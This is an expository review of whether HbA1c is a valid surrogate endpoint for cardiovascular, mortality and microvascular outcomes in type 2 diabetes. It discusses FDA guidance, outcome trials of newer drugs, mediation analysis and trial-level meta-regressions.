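Concern over rosiglitazone led the FDA to change its requirements for drug companies (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*). The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), published ten months after ACCORD stopped, still accepted HbA1c as a measure of whether a drug for type 2 diabetes worked, but it also newly required companies to show that the drug did not raise cardiovascular risk by an unacceptable amount.

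The test used the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio, roughly the largest increase in risk that the data had not ruled out. The FDA required this upper end to be below 1.8 before approval. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If it was already below 1.3, the company usually needed no further trial. The FDA added that an estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8.

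These limits determined the size of the trials. If a drug truly has no effect on risk, a trial needs about 91 events (4 × 7.84 ÷ (ln 1.8)², using the earlier formula) for an 80% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit, and about 456 for the same chance of meeting the 1.3 limit. At 2% a year, 456 events require nearly 23,000 patient-years, about 65 times the old minimum. A trial of that size would meet the 1.3 limit only if the observed increase in risk was no more than about 8%.

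Companies recruited patients who already had heart disease because they have cardiovascular events more often. A trial large enough to rule out a 30% increase in risk can also detect a moderate benefit, and some of the new drugs had one.

In March 2020, the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). None of the completed trials had found an increased risk of ischemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow, such as heart attacks), and some had found a reduction. The draft replaces the limits of 1.8 and 1.3 with a minimum amount of experience with the drug: 4,000 patient-years in late-stage trials, with at least 1,500 patients treated for a year and 500 for two. At least 600 patients must have cardiovascular disease, 600 must be over 65, and 500 must have moderate to severe kidney disease. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026.

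The agency's statement about ischemic risk doesn't cover heart failure, which isn't an ischemic event. The 2008 guidance didn't name heart failure among the events companies should count, although it allowed for other events. In 2018, the FDA's advisers asked for safety data on more than blocked arteries, and one of the trials had already shown the need for such data.

### Five drugs against placebo

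The drugs in the table lower glucose in three ways. Saxagliptin and sitagliptin are DPP-4 inhibitors, tablets that prolong the action of gut hormones which stimulate insulin release after a meal. Empagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor, which makes the kidneys pass glucose and some salt and water into the urine. Liraglutide and semaglutide are GLP-1 receptor agonists, injections that imitate one of these hormones and reduce appetite.

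In each trial, patients took the drug or a placebo alongside their usual treatment. The hazard ratios come from the trials' main reports, which Scirica, Green, Zinman, Marso and their colleagues published between 2013 and 2016.

| Drug (trial) | HbA1c below placebo, in points | MACE | Death from any cause | Hospital admission for heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin (SAVOR) | 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) | 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51) |
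| Sitagliptin (TECOS) | 0.3 | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.10) | 1.01 (0.90 to 1.14) | 1.00 (0.83 to 1.20) |
| Empagliflozin (EMPA-REG) | 0.6 at first, about 0.3 by the end | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) | 0.68 (0.57 to 0.82) | 0.65 (0.50 to 0.85) |
| Liraglutide (LEADER) | 0.4 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) | 0.85 (0.74 to 0.97) | 0.87 (0.73 to 1.05) |
| Semaglutide (SUSTAIN-6) | 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.95) | 1.05 (0.74 to 1.50) | 1.11 (0.77 to 1.61) |

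By the end of their trials, saxagliptin, sitagliptin and empagliflozin had all lowered HbA1c by about 0.3 points relative to placebo. Yet saxagliptin increased admissions for heart failure by 27%, sitagliptin left them unchanged, and empagliflozin reduced them by 35%. Death rates also differed widely. For both outcomes, the difference between saxagliptin and empagliflozin is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

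Comparing separate trials is less reliable than comparing groups within one. The patients differed, and the HbA1c gap in EMPA-REG was wider at the start. But at the UKPDS rate of 14% fewer deaths per point of HbA1c, even a lasting gap of 0.6 points would predict only about 9% fewer deaths (1 − 0.86^0.6), and deaths were 32% lower in EMPA-REG. Differences between the patients would have to be very large to account for the rest.

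The EMPA-REG results also suggest that the benefit did not come from lowering glucose. *Glucose-lowering therapy in type 2 diabetes* reports that cardiovascular deaths fell by 38%, while nonfatal heart attacks and strokes did not clearly change. Deaths from worsening heart failure fell from 0.8% to 0.2% of patients. A drug that worked by slowing damage to the arteries would be expected to prevent nonfatal heart attacks too. *Cardiovascular benefits of sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors in diabetic and nondiabetic patients* reports that the higher of the trial's two doses lowered HbA1c more but did not clearly give more protection.

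Semaglutide produced the largest fall in HbA1c and the largest reduction in MACE, which is consistent with HbA1c being a useful guide. However, death rates in its trial were about the same in both groups, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Liraglutide reduced deaths with roughly half the fall in HbA1c. Even two drugs of the same class, saxagliptin and sitagliptin, had different results for heart failure.

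### Tirzepatide against dulaglutide

SURPASS-CVOT, reported in 2025, randomly assigned 13,299 people with type 2 diabetes and narrowed arteries to tirzepatide or dulaglutide. Tirzepatide mimics two gut hormones, and dulaglutide is a GLP-1 drug that had already reduced cardiovascular events in the REWIND trial. A placebo would have been hard to justify for patients who could take a drug known to protect them.

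Tirzepatide lowered HbA1c by about 0.8 points more than dulaglutide and body weight by 6 to 7 kg more, according to *Optimal Medical Therapy Targeting Metabolic Status for Secondary Prevention*. In the tirzepatide group, 12.2% had a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, compared with 13.1% in the dulaglutide group (hazard ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.01). The UKPDS gradient predicts about 11% fewer heart attacks for a gap of 0.8 points. The confidence interval includes a reduction of that size, but it also includes no difference.

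Deaths from any cause were 16% less common with tirzepatide (hazard ratio 0.84, confidence interval 0.75 to 0.94). *GIP in Cardiovascular and Kidney Disease* describes this as an exploratory finding that needs confirmation. Even if the difference is real, it can't be attributed to HbA1c, because the groups also differed in weight and blood pressure.

The trial's formal purpose was to show that tirzepatide was no worse than dulaglutide, which required the upper end of the interval to stay below 1.05. The researchers chose that limit to ensure that tirzepatide kept at least half of dulaglutide's benefit over placebo. *SURPASS‐CVOT and the Emerging Biology of Cardiometabolic Benefit* (Corrao, Cosentino and Federici, 2026) notes that the limit is disputed, since a stricter calculation gives about 1.005. Tirzepatide would narrowly miss the stricter limit.

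### How much of the benefit comes through HbA1c?

Mediation analysis tries to divide a drug's effect into the part that works through some measured change, such as a fall in HbA1c, and the part that doesn't. The simplest version fits the trial's data twice. The first model includes only which treatment each patient received. The second also includes each patient's HbA1c during the trial. If the drug protects patients entirely by lowering HbA1c, then patients with the same HbA1c should do equally well with or without it, and the drug's hazard ratio in the second model should move to 1. The share that HbA1c accounts for is

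share = (ln HR before adjustment − ln HR after adjustment) ÷ ln HR before adjustment

In REWIND, dulaglutide's hazard ratio for MACE was 0.882. *Exploring potential mediators of the cardiovascular benefit of dulaglutide* (Konig, Riddle and colleagues, 2021) adjusted for each patient's running average HbA1c, and the ratio rose to 0.923. The logarithms of the two ratios are −0.126 and −0.080, so HbA1c accounts for about 36% of the benefit. Adjusting for the most recent change in HbA1c instead gave a share of 17%.

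Researchers also applied more elaborate methods to the GLP-1 trials. Buse, Bain and colleagues, in *Cardiovascular risk reduction with liraglutide*, estimated how many liraglutide patients would have avoided a cardiovascular event if their HbA1c had followed the course it would have taken on placebo. Peng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal and subgroup disparities in mediation effects on cardiovascular outcomes*, used a method that tracks how the mediated share changes over time. The table shows the results, with 95% confidence intervals where reported.

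| Drug and outcome | Method | Share through HbA1c |
|---|---|---|
| Dulaglutide, MACE | adjust for latest change, or for average | 17% or 36% |
| Liraglutide, MACE | adjust for latest change, or for average | 10% or 41% |
| Liraglutide, MACE | Buse and colleagues' main method | 82% (12 to 449%) |
| Liraglutide, MACE | Peng and colleagues' method | 38% (14 to 195%) |
| Semaglutide, MACE | Peng and colleagues' method | 52% (30 to 87%) |
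| Empagliflozin, cardiovascular death | adjust for latest change, or for average | 3% or 23% |

For liraglutide, estimates of this share range from 10% to 82% in the same 9,340 patients. The intervals can go above 100% because the share is calculated by dividing by the drug's total benefit, which is itself uncertain. A share of 449% reflects only the imprecision of the estimate and has no sensible clinical meaning.

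All these methods assume that no unmeasured factor affects both HbA1c and the risk of an event. A trial randomizes the drug but not each patient's HbA1c, so the second model has the same weakness as the UKPDS gradient. Patients whose HbA1c stays high may, for example, be skipping other medicines. Weight loss also lowers HbA1c and may protect the heart in other ways, and the analysis can wrongly attribute that protection to the lower HbA1c.

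Buse and colleagues checked some of these possibilities. Excluding events that occurred while patients were off treatment raised the share to 93%, which suggests that skipped doses did not create the result. Giving the placebo group the liraglutide group's HbA1c, instead of the reverse, lowered the share to 47%. They still conclude that HbA1c could be a cause of the benefit or a marker for something they did not measure.

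The LDL cholesterol result in the REWIND analysis is another reason for caution. Dulaglutide barely changed LDL (by 0.05 mmol/L), and LDL did not significantly predict events in the trial. Yet adjusting for LDL moved the hazard ratio further than adjusting for HbA1c did, so LDL nominally accounted for 48% of the drug's effect. Konig and colleagues sensibly did not count LDL as a mediator. But since the method can give 48% for an implausible mediator, the 36% it gave for HbA1c is weak evidence of mediation.

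For empagliflozin, the strongest candidates were hematocrit and hemoglobin, which measure how concentrated the blood is and rise when the body loses fluid. *How do SGLT2 inhibitors protect the kidney?* found that the same two measures were also the strongest candidates for explaining how the drug protects the kidneys. These findings fit the drop in heart failure, but they also depend on the assumption about unmeasured factors.

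### Is lowering glucose useless, then?

The differences in HbA1c were too small for the saxagliptin and sitagliptin trials to show that lowering glucose does nothing for the heart, or for the empagliflozin trial to show that only a drug's other effects matter. On the UKPDS gradient, a gap of 0.3 points would mean only about 4% fewer heart attacks. Detecting a reduction that small would take around 15,000 events, and LEADER recorded 1,302. The results for saxagliptin and sitagliptin are therefore what one would expect if the gradient were correct and the drugs had no other effect on the arteries.

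The gaps were small partly by design, because doctors in these trials could add other glucose-lowering drugs, and patients on placebo needed them more often. The trials were meant to isolate the effects of a particular drug, so they are a poor test of glucose control in general. ACCORD, ADVANCE and VADT are a better test, since their groups differed by 0.7 to 1.5 points. In their pooled results, patients with tighter glucose control had about 15% fewer heart attacks but no fewer deaths.

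The successful drugs do more than lower glucose. Empagliflozin protected heart failure patients about equally whether or not they had diabetes. Semaglutide reduced cardiovascular events in SELECT, a trial of overweight people without diabetes. *Incretin analogues as cardiovascular agents* notes that this benefit began to appear within months, before patients had lost much weight, so weight loss doesn't fully explain it either.

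Lowering glucose can still have a benefit, but these other effects are often larger and can be harmful. A fall in HbA1c is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a new drug will do to the heart. Meta-regressions examine this problem more formally by comparing the fall in HbA1c with the benefit across many trials.

### When the eyes get worse first

HbA1c has some of its best evidence as a proxy for retinal damage, but even there, lowering it rapidly can do temporary harm. In the DCCT, retinopathy worsened during the first year in 13.1% of the intensive group and 7.6% of the conventional group, although the intensive group's eyes did much better in the long run. Doctors call the initial setback early worsening and have also seen it after weight-loss surgery.

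SUSTAIN-6 drew new attention to it. Over two years, 3.0% of the semaglutide group had retinopathy complications, compared with 1.8% of the placebo group. *The science of safety* lists these complications as bleeding into the eye, blindness due to diabetes, and the need for laser treatment or injections into the eye. Of the five trials in the table, SUSTAIN-6 had the largest fall in HbA1c.

Later analyses suggest that the rapid fall in HbA1c caused the extra complications. They came early, mostly in patients who already had retinopathy and whose HbA1c dropped sharply in the first 16 weeks, and patients on insulin were at higher risk. *Semaglutide and the Retina* reports that among patients with existing retinopathy, worsening was most common in those whose HbA1c fell by more than 1.5 points, whether they took semaglutide or placebo. Since insulin had the same effect in the DCCT, the result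 can be explained without a toxic effect specific to semaglutide.

A direct effect of the drug on the retina still can't be ruled out, because the retina has receptors for GLP-1. *Retinal Outcomes in Diabetes* points out that nobody graded the patients' retinas in a standard way at the start of SUSTAIN-6, and the analyses of how fast HbA1c fell were done afterwards. In a meta-analysis described in *The Effects of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists on Retinal Microvascular Alterations*, the odds of rapid worsening were 23% higher (5 to 44%) across four large trials of GLP-1 drugs. Either a direct effect or a rapid fall in HbA1c could explain this, since all of these drugs lower HbA1c.

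More recent evidence suggests that only certain patients are at risk. *Beyond Glycemic Control* cites a population study in which a rapid fall in HbA1c did not always lead to early worsening, particularly when retinopathy was mild. A September 2026 review, *Divergent ocular safety profiles of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists*, places the risk in roughly the first 16 to 26 weeks and finds neutral or protective effects later. But the early and late results come from different studies, and researchers have not yet followed the same patients on these drugs through both periods.

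SUSTAIN-6 was too short to show whether the semaglutide group would eventually have had healthier eyes. For every 1,000 patients, semaglutide led to about 12 more retinopathy complications over two years, and about 23 fewer patients had a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death. The benefit probably outweighs the risk for someone with healthy retinas, since most of the eye complications occurred in people who already had retinopathy. The choice is harder for someone with advanced retinopathy, who could not tell from a rapidly falling HbA1c that their eyes were at risk.

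## How well does HbA1c pass statistical tests of a surrogate?

Between 2003 and 2012, all 26 trials that led the FDA to approve a diabetes treatment used HbA1c as their main measure of benefit. Baechle, Scherler and colleagues (2022), in *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?*, note that investigators discussed this choice in only seven of those trials. In three of the seven, they justified it by claiming that HbA1c met the highest standard of evidence for a surrogate. Statisticians have been working out what such a standard should be since the 1980s, and whether HbA1c meets it depends heavily on which patient outcome it stands in for.

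### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed four conditions that researchers can check within a single trial:

1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the patient outcome.
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome.
4. Among patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet because it requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the surrogate. HbA1c nearly met it in the DCCT, where it accounted for nearly all of the benefit. It fell far short in ACCORD, where patients on intensive treatment died more often than patients on standard treatment with the same average HbA1c. ADVANCE can't be used to test HbA1c against deaths because it found no clear effect of treatment on deaths.

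Even a clear pass or fail can mislead. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to have the same HbA1c differs from running an experiment that sets their HbA1c. In the invented example of easy and resistant diabetes, HbA1c would fail the fourth condition because of an imbalance between the patients being compared, even though the treatment harmed no one. An imbalance in the other direction could hide a real harm and let a bad surrogate pass.

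### Comparing trials instead of patients

Later tests use data from many trials to distinguish an individual-level association (patients with lower HbA1c have fewer heart attacks) from a trial-level association (treatments that lower HbA1c more also prevent more heart attacks). A regulator who knows only a new drug's effect on HbA1c needs the trial-level association to predict what the drug will do for patients.

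The ICH, an international body that writes guidelines for drug trials, requires both. Daniels and Hughes turned the trial-level requirement into a regression in which each trial supplies one point:

ln(risk ratio for the outcome) = a + b × (difference in HbA1c) + e

The difference in HbA1c is the drug group's value minus the comparison group's, so it is negative when the drug lowers HbA1c. The logarithm is also negative when the drug prevents events. For a valid surrogate, the three terms on the right must behave as follows:

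- The slope b must be clearly above zero, so that larger falls in HbA1c go with larger benefits.
- The intercept a must be zero. Otherwise, a drug that left HbA1c unchanged would still help or harm patients.
- The scatter e must be close to zero, so that two drugs with the same effect on HbA1c have the same effect on the outcome. The correlation between the true effects is then close to 1.

Saxagliptin and empagliflozin are an example of scatter, since they lowered HbA1c about equally but had opposite effects on heart failure.

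In the Daniels and Hughes model, e describes scatter in the true effects. Each trial only estimates its true effect, with an error that depends mainly on how many events it recorded. The model accounts for this error separately. An ordinary correlation coefficient mixes it with the real scatter, so a perfect surrogate can show a weak correlation if the trials are small.

A related measure, the surrogate threshold effect, is the smallest change in the surrogate needed to predict with 95% confidence that a new drug has some benefit. Suppose the intercept is zero, the slope is exactly 0.15, and the true effects scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.05. A new drug would then have to lower HbA1c by at least 0.65 points (1.96 × 0.05 ÷ 0.15) to support a confident prediction that it prevents events. Uncertainty about the slope raises the threshold. If the slope could plausibly be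 zero, even a very large fall in HbA1c can't support that prediction.

### How a drug can lower HbA1c and raise deaths

It takes very little to produce a surrogate paradox like the one in ACCORD, where lower HbA1c came with more deaths. Suppose a drug lowers HbA1c by 0.7 points, and suppose lower glucose really does reduce deaths by 14% per point. This effect multiplies the death rate by 0.90 (0.86^0.7). The drug also strains the heart, which multiplies the death rate by 1.20. The net ratio is

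0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08

If 100 of 1,000 patients would have died without the drug, 108 die with it. This harm doesn't show in the HbA1c results, because HbA1c fell as intended and patients with lower values still died less often within each group. Any separate harm that raises deaths by more than 11% (1 ÷ 0.90 = 1.11) would cancel the benefit.

Raising the dose could reduce or increase deaths, depending on whether the strain on the heart grows with it. Suppose a higher dose lowers HbA1c by 1.4 points. If the strain stays the same, the net ratio is 0.81 × 1.20 = 0.97, and the drug now saves lives. In a regression across several such drugs, the slope would still have the right sign, and the harm would show up in the intercept. But if the strain grows with the dose, the ratio is 0.81 × 1.44 = 1.17, and the drug that lowers HbA1c most also kills the most patients. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* makes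 the same distinction for cancer drugs. Improvements in the surrogate can still predict longer survival if toxicity is independent of them, but may not if toxicity increases with them.

The paradox can arise from a common cause as well as from a direct harm. Good general health, for example, can link low HbA1c to survival even if lowering HbA1c does nothing or does harm.

The paradox can also occur when the treatment improves the surrogate in some patients but the outcome depends on the surrogate in others. In an invented trial, 900 low-risk patients have a 1% risk of death whatever their HbA1c, and a drug lowers their HbA1c by one point. In the other 100 patients, who are high-risk, the drug raises HbA1c by one point, which increases their risk of death from 20% to 24%. Average HbA1c falls by 0.8 points, but expected deaths rise from 29 to 33.

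*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* warns that a surrogate can pass tests from either of the two main statistical frameworks and still produce the surrogate paradox.

### Deaths in 205 trials

Baechle and colleagues applied the Daniels and Hughes criteria to deaths from any cause. They used trials from a systematic review that compared drugs for type 2 diabetes with each other or with placebo for at least 24 weeks. Some trials had more than two groups, so 205 trials gave 346 comparisons, each with an effect on HbA1c and an effect on deaths. On average, HbA1c was about half a point lower with the experimental treatment.

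The slope was 0.129 (95% confidence interval −0.043 to 0.302), the intercept was 0.022 (−0.125 to 0.170) and the correlation was −0.010 (−0.145 to 0.134). Baechle and colleagues conclude that HbA1c met none of the three criteria and is not a valid surrogate for mortality.

That conclusion is too strong for the data. A slope of 0.129 means 12% fewer deaths per one-point reduction in HbA1c (1 − e^−0.129), close to the 14% in the UKPDS observational data. The interval runs from 26% fewer deaths to 4% more. The intercept is close to zero, as a valid surrogate requires, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that HbA1c passes this test.

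The main problem is that the whole analysis included only 361 deaths, fewer than two per trial, while ACCORD alone had 460. The median trial lasted 26 weeks. With so few deaths, chance moves a trial's log risk ratio by more than 1, while a 14% reduction in the risk of death per point of HbA1c would move it by only about 0.15 per point. Even a perfect surrogate would therefore show a correlation below about 0.1, and the reported interval includes correlations of that size.

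Baechle and colleagues also analyzed the absolute difference in deaths, and report that its narrow confidence interval excludes any clinically useful relationship. But the interval is narrow mainly because only about 0.3% of participants died. At that death rate, 14% fewer deaths would be a difference of 0.04 percentage points. The interval extends to 0.117 percentage points per point of HbA1c, or roughly 40% fewer deaths.

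The researchers foresaw this problem. They asked the investigators of 243 trials for longer follow-up, and 63 replied, but they obtained follow-up data for only 13 trials. They also weighted each pair by the precision of its HbA1c result rather than its mortality result, because they feared that the few deaths would produce extreme weights. A trial with no deaths could therefore count as much as one with several.

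The trials of intensive control are a better test for deaths. In the four large ones (UKPDS, ACCORD, ADVANCE and VADT), the difference in HbA1c between the intensive and standard groups averaged about 0.9 percentage points, weighted by the number of patients. A slope of 0.129 would predict 11% fewer deaths, but the Cochrane review's pooled ratio for death was 1.00, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.08. Lowering HbA1c did not have the predicted effect on survival, at least with the drugs and targets in those trials.

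### A strict German cutoff

*Glycated hemoglobin as a surrogate for evaluating the effectiveness of drugs* (Rivera, Rodríguez-Zúñiga and colleagues, 2021) tested HbA1c as a surrogate for several outcomes in 19 placebo-controlled trials of drugs for type 2 diabetes. It used a cutoff from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, which counted HbA1c as valid only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the correlation was at least 0.85.

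| Outcome | Correlation with the effect on HbA1c (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.81 (0.54 to 0.93) |
| Death from any cause | 0.34 (−0.14 to 0.69) |
| Heart attack | 0.20 (−0.30 to 0.61) |
| Heart failure | 0.08 (−0.40 to 0.53) |
| Kidney injury | −0.04 (−0.52 to 0.47) |

None of the outcomes met the cutoff. With 19 trials, the observed correlation would have to be about 0.94 for the lower end of its interval to reach 0.85, and sampling error alone would usually keep it below that. Missing the cutoff is therefore weak evidence by itself. The correlation was strong for stroke but close to zero for heart failure and kidney injury. This difference is more informative, because the trials were large and each had at least 20 of the relevant events.

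Rivera's slope corresponds to 27% fewer deaths per point of HbA1c reduction, but the interval runs from 55% fewer to 16% more. This estimate is compatible with the one from Baechle and colleagues. Both Rivera and Baechle's group describe their result as a failure of HbA1c, but neither result settles whether reductions in HbA1c predict fewer deaths.

### A correlation of 0.88 for MACE

*Glycosylated Hemoglobin as a Surrogate for the Prevention of Cardiovascular Events* reaches the opposite conclusion, that HbA1c is an appropriate surrogate for cardiovascular events. It covers 14 cardiovascular outcome trials that compared a newer drug with placebo, in which 12,114 of 128,149 patients had a major cardiovascular event. The fall in HbA1c and the reduction in these events had a correlation of 0.88 (0.67 to 0.96).

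This analysis is a stronger test than the one by Baechle and colleagues because it has far more events. But its lower limit of 0.67 would also fail the German cutoff, and its correlation of 0.88 is suspiciously high. The trials had about 865 events each on average, so chance moves a trial's log hazard ratio by about 0.07 (2 ÷ √865). The drugs' effects on HbA1c differed by a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 points, which at 14% per point would move the log hazard ratio by 0.03. If HbA1c were a perfect surrogate with that slope, the correlation would be only about 0.4. The higher value suggests that the true slope is much steeper, that something else varies along with HbA1c, or that chance inflated the correlation.

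Weight loss, for example, varied along with HbA1c, and its correlation with MACE was 0.81. When the researchers put both into one model, only HbA1c remained significant, but 14 trials are weak grounds for choosing between two correlated variables.

Baechle and colleagues deliberately left out such trials. They argue that only 4 to 38% of people with type 2 diabetes would have qualified for the best-known ones, and that doctors could give extra glucose-lowering drugs to either group. The extra drugs would distort a regression because they narrowed the HbA1c gap between the groups. If a drug alone lowered HbA1c by 0.8 points but the measured gap was 0.4, dividing its benefit by 0.4 would make each point of reduction look twice as beneficial. But leaving out the outcome trials also excludes most of the recorded deaths and heart attacks.

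Shimazawa and Ikeda (2019), in *Imbalance in glycemic control between the treatment and placebo groups*, examined 12 of these trials and argued that the remaining gaps in glucose control, which was poorer on placebo, may have made the new drugs look better than they were. A reply, *Differences in glycemic control between the treatment arms in cardiovascular outcome trials*, objects that this argument treats an association seen across patients as if it were the effect of treatment.

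### Which cardiovascular events?

Maiorino, Longo and colleagues (2021), in *Improvement of glycemic control and reduction of major cardiovascular events*, repeated the analysis with 18 outcome trials and 161,156 patients, and also looked at each part of MACE separately. Each additional percentage point of HbA1c reduction was associated with 26% fewer MACE (p = 0.007) and 41% fewer nonfatal strokes (p = 0.008). The estimated reductions in cardiovascular death, nonfatal heart attack, heart failure and death from any cause were between 16% and 18%, and none was statistically significant.

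The researchers attribute the whole association with MACE to stroke. This slightly overstates the result, because the other estimates point the same way but are imprecise. Stroke also stood out in Rivera's analysis, though the two analyses share many trials, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Someone who accepts HbA1c as a surrogate for MACE on this evidence has better reason to expect fewer strokes than fewer heart attacks or deaths.

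*Efficacy of antihyperglycemic therapies on cardiovascular and heart failure outcomes* (Hasebe, Yoshiji and colleagues, 2023) covers the widest set of trials, 35 with 256,524 patients. The set includes UKPDS, ACCORD, ADVANCE and VADT, as well as trials of older drugs such as rosiglitazone. Each extra point of HbA1c reduction was associated with 14% fewer MACE (4 to 24%), and HbA1c accounted for 52% of the variation between trials beyond what chance would produce.

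This is the most believable slope for MACE, because it comes from the most varied treatments and agrees with the UKPDS gradient for heart attacks. But 52% is well short of the near-perfect prediction that Daniels and Hughes require. If we again assume a zero intercept and a scatter of 0.05, Hasebe's slope and its uncertainty give a surrogate threshold effect of about one point of HbA1c. Only three of the 35 trials had a larger gap.

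Hasebe and colleagues also excluded trials in which the two groups' HbA1c differed by 0.01 points or less, although such trials are the best evidence on the intercept. One of them, CAROLINA, compared linagliptin, a DPP-4 inhibitor, with the sulfonylurea glimepiride. The two groups had similar HbA1c and similar cardiovascular outcomes, as expected if HbA1c is a good surrogate, so including the trial would have helped the case for HbA1c.

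HbA1c predicted heart failure poorly in every analysis. In Hasebe's analysis, the slope was compatible with anything from 34% fewer to 21% more events per point of HbA1c. SGLT2 inhibitors and the drug class that includes rosiglitazone both lower HbA1c, but SGLT2 inhibitors reduced heart failure by 32%, while rosiglitazone and related drugs raised it by 38%. Weight change was a better predictor, with 7% fewer events per kilogram lost, but SGLT2 inhibitors reduced heart failure by more than their effect on weight would predict.

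### Drug class as a confounder

A regression across several classes of drug can show a slope even if HbA1c has no effect. In Maiorino's trials, the DPP-4 inhibitors lowered HbA1c by an average of 0.30 points and left MACE almost unchanged (hazard ratio 0.99). The GLP-1 drugs lowered HbA1c by 0.63 points and MACE by 14%. A line through these two averages gives 35% fewer events per point. The slope would be the same if the GLP-1 drugs protected the arteries in some way unrelated to glucose and also happened to lower glucose more. Results for the SGLT2 inhibitors suggest that something like this does happen, because they lowered HbA1c by 0.39 points, barely more than the DPP-4 inhibitors, but reduced MACE by 11%.

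The remedy is to compare drugs within a class. Fralick, Colacci and colleagues (2020), in *Lowering of Hemoglobin A1C and Risk of Cardiovascular Outcomes*, did this for 14 trials. Each extra half point of HbA1c reduction went with a ratio of 0.82 (0.68 to 0.98) for GLP-1 drugs, 0.97 (0.69 to 1.36) for SGLT2 inhibitors and 1.03 (0.39 to 2.74) for DPP-4 inhibitors. The last interval is too wide to rule out a large effect in either direction. Rodriguez-Valadez, Tahsin and colleagues, in *Potential Mediators for Treatment Effects of Novel Diabetes Medications*, found a significant link between HbA1c and MACE in 9 trials of GLP-1 drugs but not in 13 trials of SGLT2 inhibitors. The difference between the two classes was also significant (p = 0.04), which is better evidence that they differ than a significant result in only one of them. In Hasebe's larger set, the link was not significant within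 any single class.

The newest regression, *Cardiovascular risk reduction with glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists* (2025), covers 10 trials of GLP-1 drugs with 73,263 patients. Each additional percentage point of HbA1c reduction was associated with a 27% lower hazard ratio for MACE (p = 0.015), while weight loss was not significantly associated with MACE. The paper suggests that HbA1c may be a useful surrogate for the cardiovascular benefit of these drugs.

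HbA1c may well track the benefit of GLP-1 drugs, but not necessarily because lowering glucose causes that benefit. A stronger or longer-acting GLP-1 drug lowers HbA1c more and also has larger effects of every other kind, so HbA1c could be a measure of how strongly the drug is acting. Semaglutide's benefit in people without diabetes fits this explanation. A 2026 review, *GLP-1 receptor agonists beyond glycemic control*, calls the 27% figure hypothesis-generating and warns that it cannot establish a cause.

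SURPASS-CVOT provides a rough check on the regression, which does not include it. HbA1c differed by 0.8 points between the trial's two arms. For that difference, a slope of 27% per point predicts 22% fewer MACE with tirzepatide than with dulaglutide (1 − 0.73^0.8), a larger reduction than any in the trial's confidence interval. Hasebe's slope of 14% per point predicts 11% fewer, which is within the interval. The check isn't decisive, because the 27% slope is uncertain and tirzepatide also acts on a second hormone receptor.

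The table gives the change in events for each extra point of HbA1c reduction.

| Analysis | Trials | Outcome | Change per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baechle and colleagues | 205 drug trials, mostly short | Death | 12% fewer (26% fewer to 4% more) |
| Rivera and colleagues | 19 placebo-controlled | Death | 27% fewer (55% fewer to 16% more) |
| Maiorino and colleagues | 18 of newer drugs | Death | 18% fewer (p = 0.19) |
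| Maiorino and colleagues | 18 of newer drugs | MACE | 26% fewer (p = 0.007) |
| Hasebe and colleagues | 35 of drugs, targets and lifestyle | MACE | 14% fewer (4 to 24% fewer) |
| *Cardiovascular risk reduction with glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonists* | 10 of GLP-1 drugs | MACE | 27% fewer (p = 0.015) |
| Hasebe and colleagues | 35 of drugs, targets and lifestyle | Heart failure | 11% fewer (34% fewer to 21% more) |

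Comparing patients of different ages within each drug class avoids the problem of comparing classes. ACP's *SGLT-2, GLP-1 effects on cardiovascular risk differ by age* (2025) summarizes a meta-analysis of 601 trials. SGLT2 inhibitors lowered HbA1c less in older patients than in younger ones but protected them more against MACE, with the hazard ratio multiplied by 0.76 (0.62 to 0.93) for each 30 years of age. Taken alone or with one other drug, GLP-1 drugs lowered HbA1c more in older patients but protected them less, with the hazard ratio multiplied by 1.47 (1.07 to 2.02) over the same age difference. Only six trials supplied individual data on MACE, so the estimates could change. If they hold, a doctor who used the fall in HbA1c to judge which patients benefited most from either class would tend to rank them in the wrong order.

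### Eyes, kidneys and nerves

HbA1c works best as a surrogate for microvascular complications, and even the reply to Shimazawa and Ikeda accepts high glucose as a proven target for these complications. The evidence comes mainly from a few trials designed to change glucose itself, and their results are fairly consistent per point of HbA1c. In the DCCT, a 2.0-point difference in HbA1c was associated with 54% less progression of existing retinopathy, or 32% less per point (1 − 0.46^(1/2.0)). Similar calculations give reductions per point of 27% for microvascular complications in the UKPDS and 30% for new or worsening kidney disease in ADVANCE.

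Some results fit less well. New retinopathy in the DCCT fell by 51% per point of HbA1c, while VADT found no clear benefit to the eyes despite a 1.5-point gap in HbA1c. A constant percentage per point is also a simplification. *Preventing and Managing Vascular Complications in Adolescents With Type 1 Diabetes* describes the DCCT relationship as continuous but not linear, with little risk left below 7%. It also notes that the DCCT excluded people with high blood pressure or high cholesterol, whose small vessels may respond differently.

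Observational evidence suggests the same contrast between small and large vessels. *Changes in HbA1c during the first six years after the diagnosis* followed Danish patients newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. Those whose HbA1c rose faster in the first six years had more microvascular disease over the next 13 years, but not more macrovascular disease or deaths.

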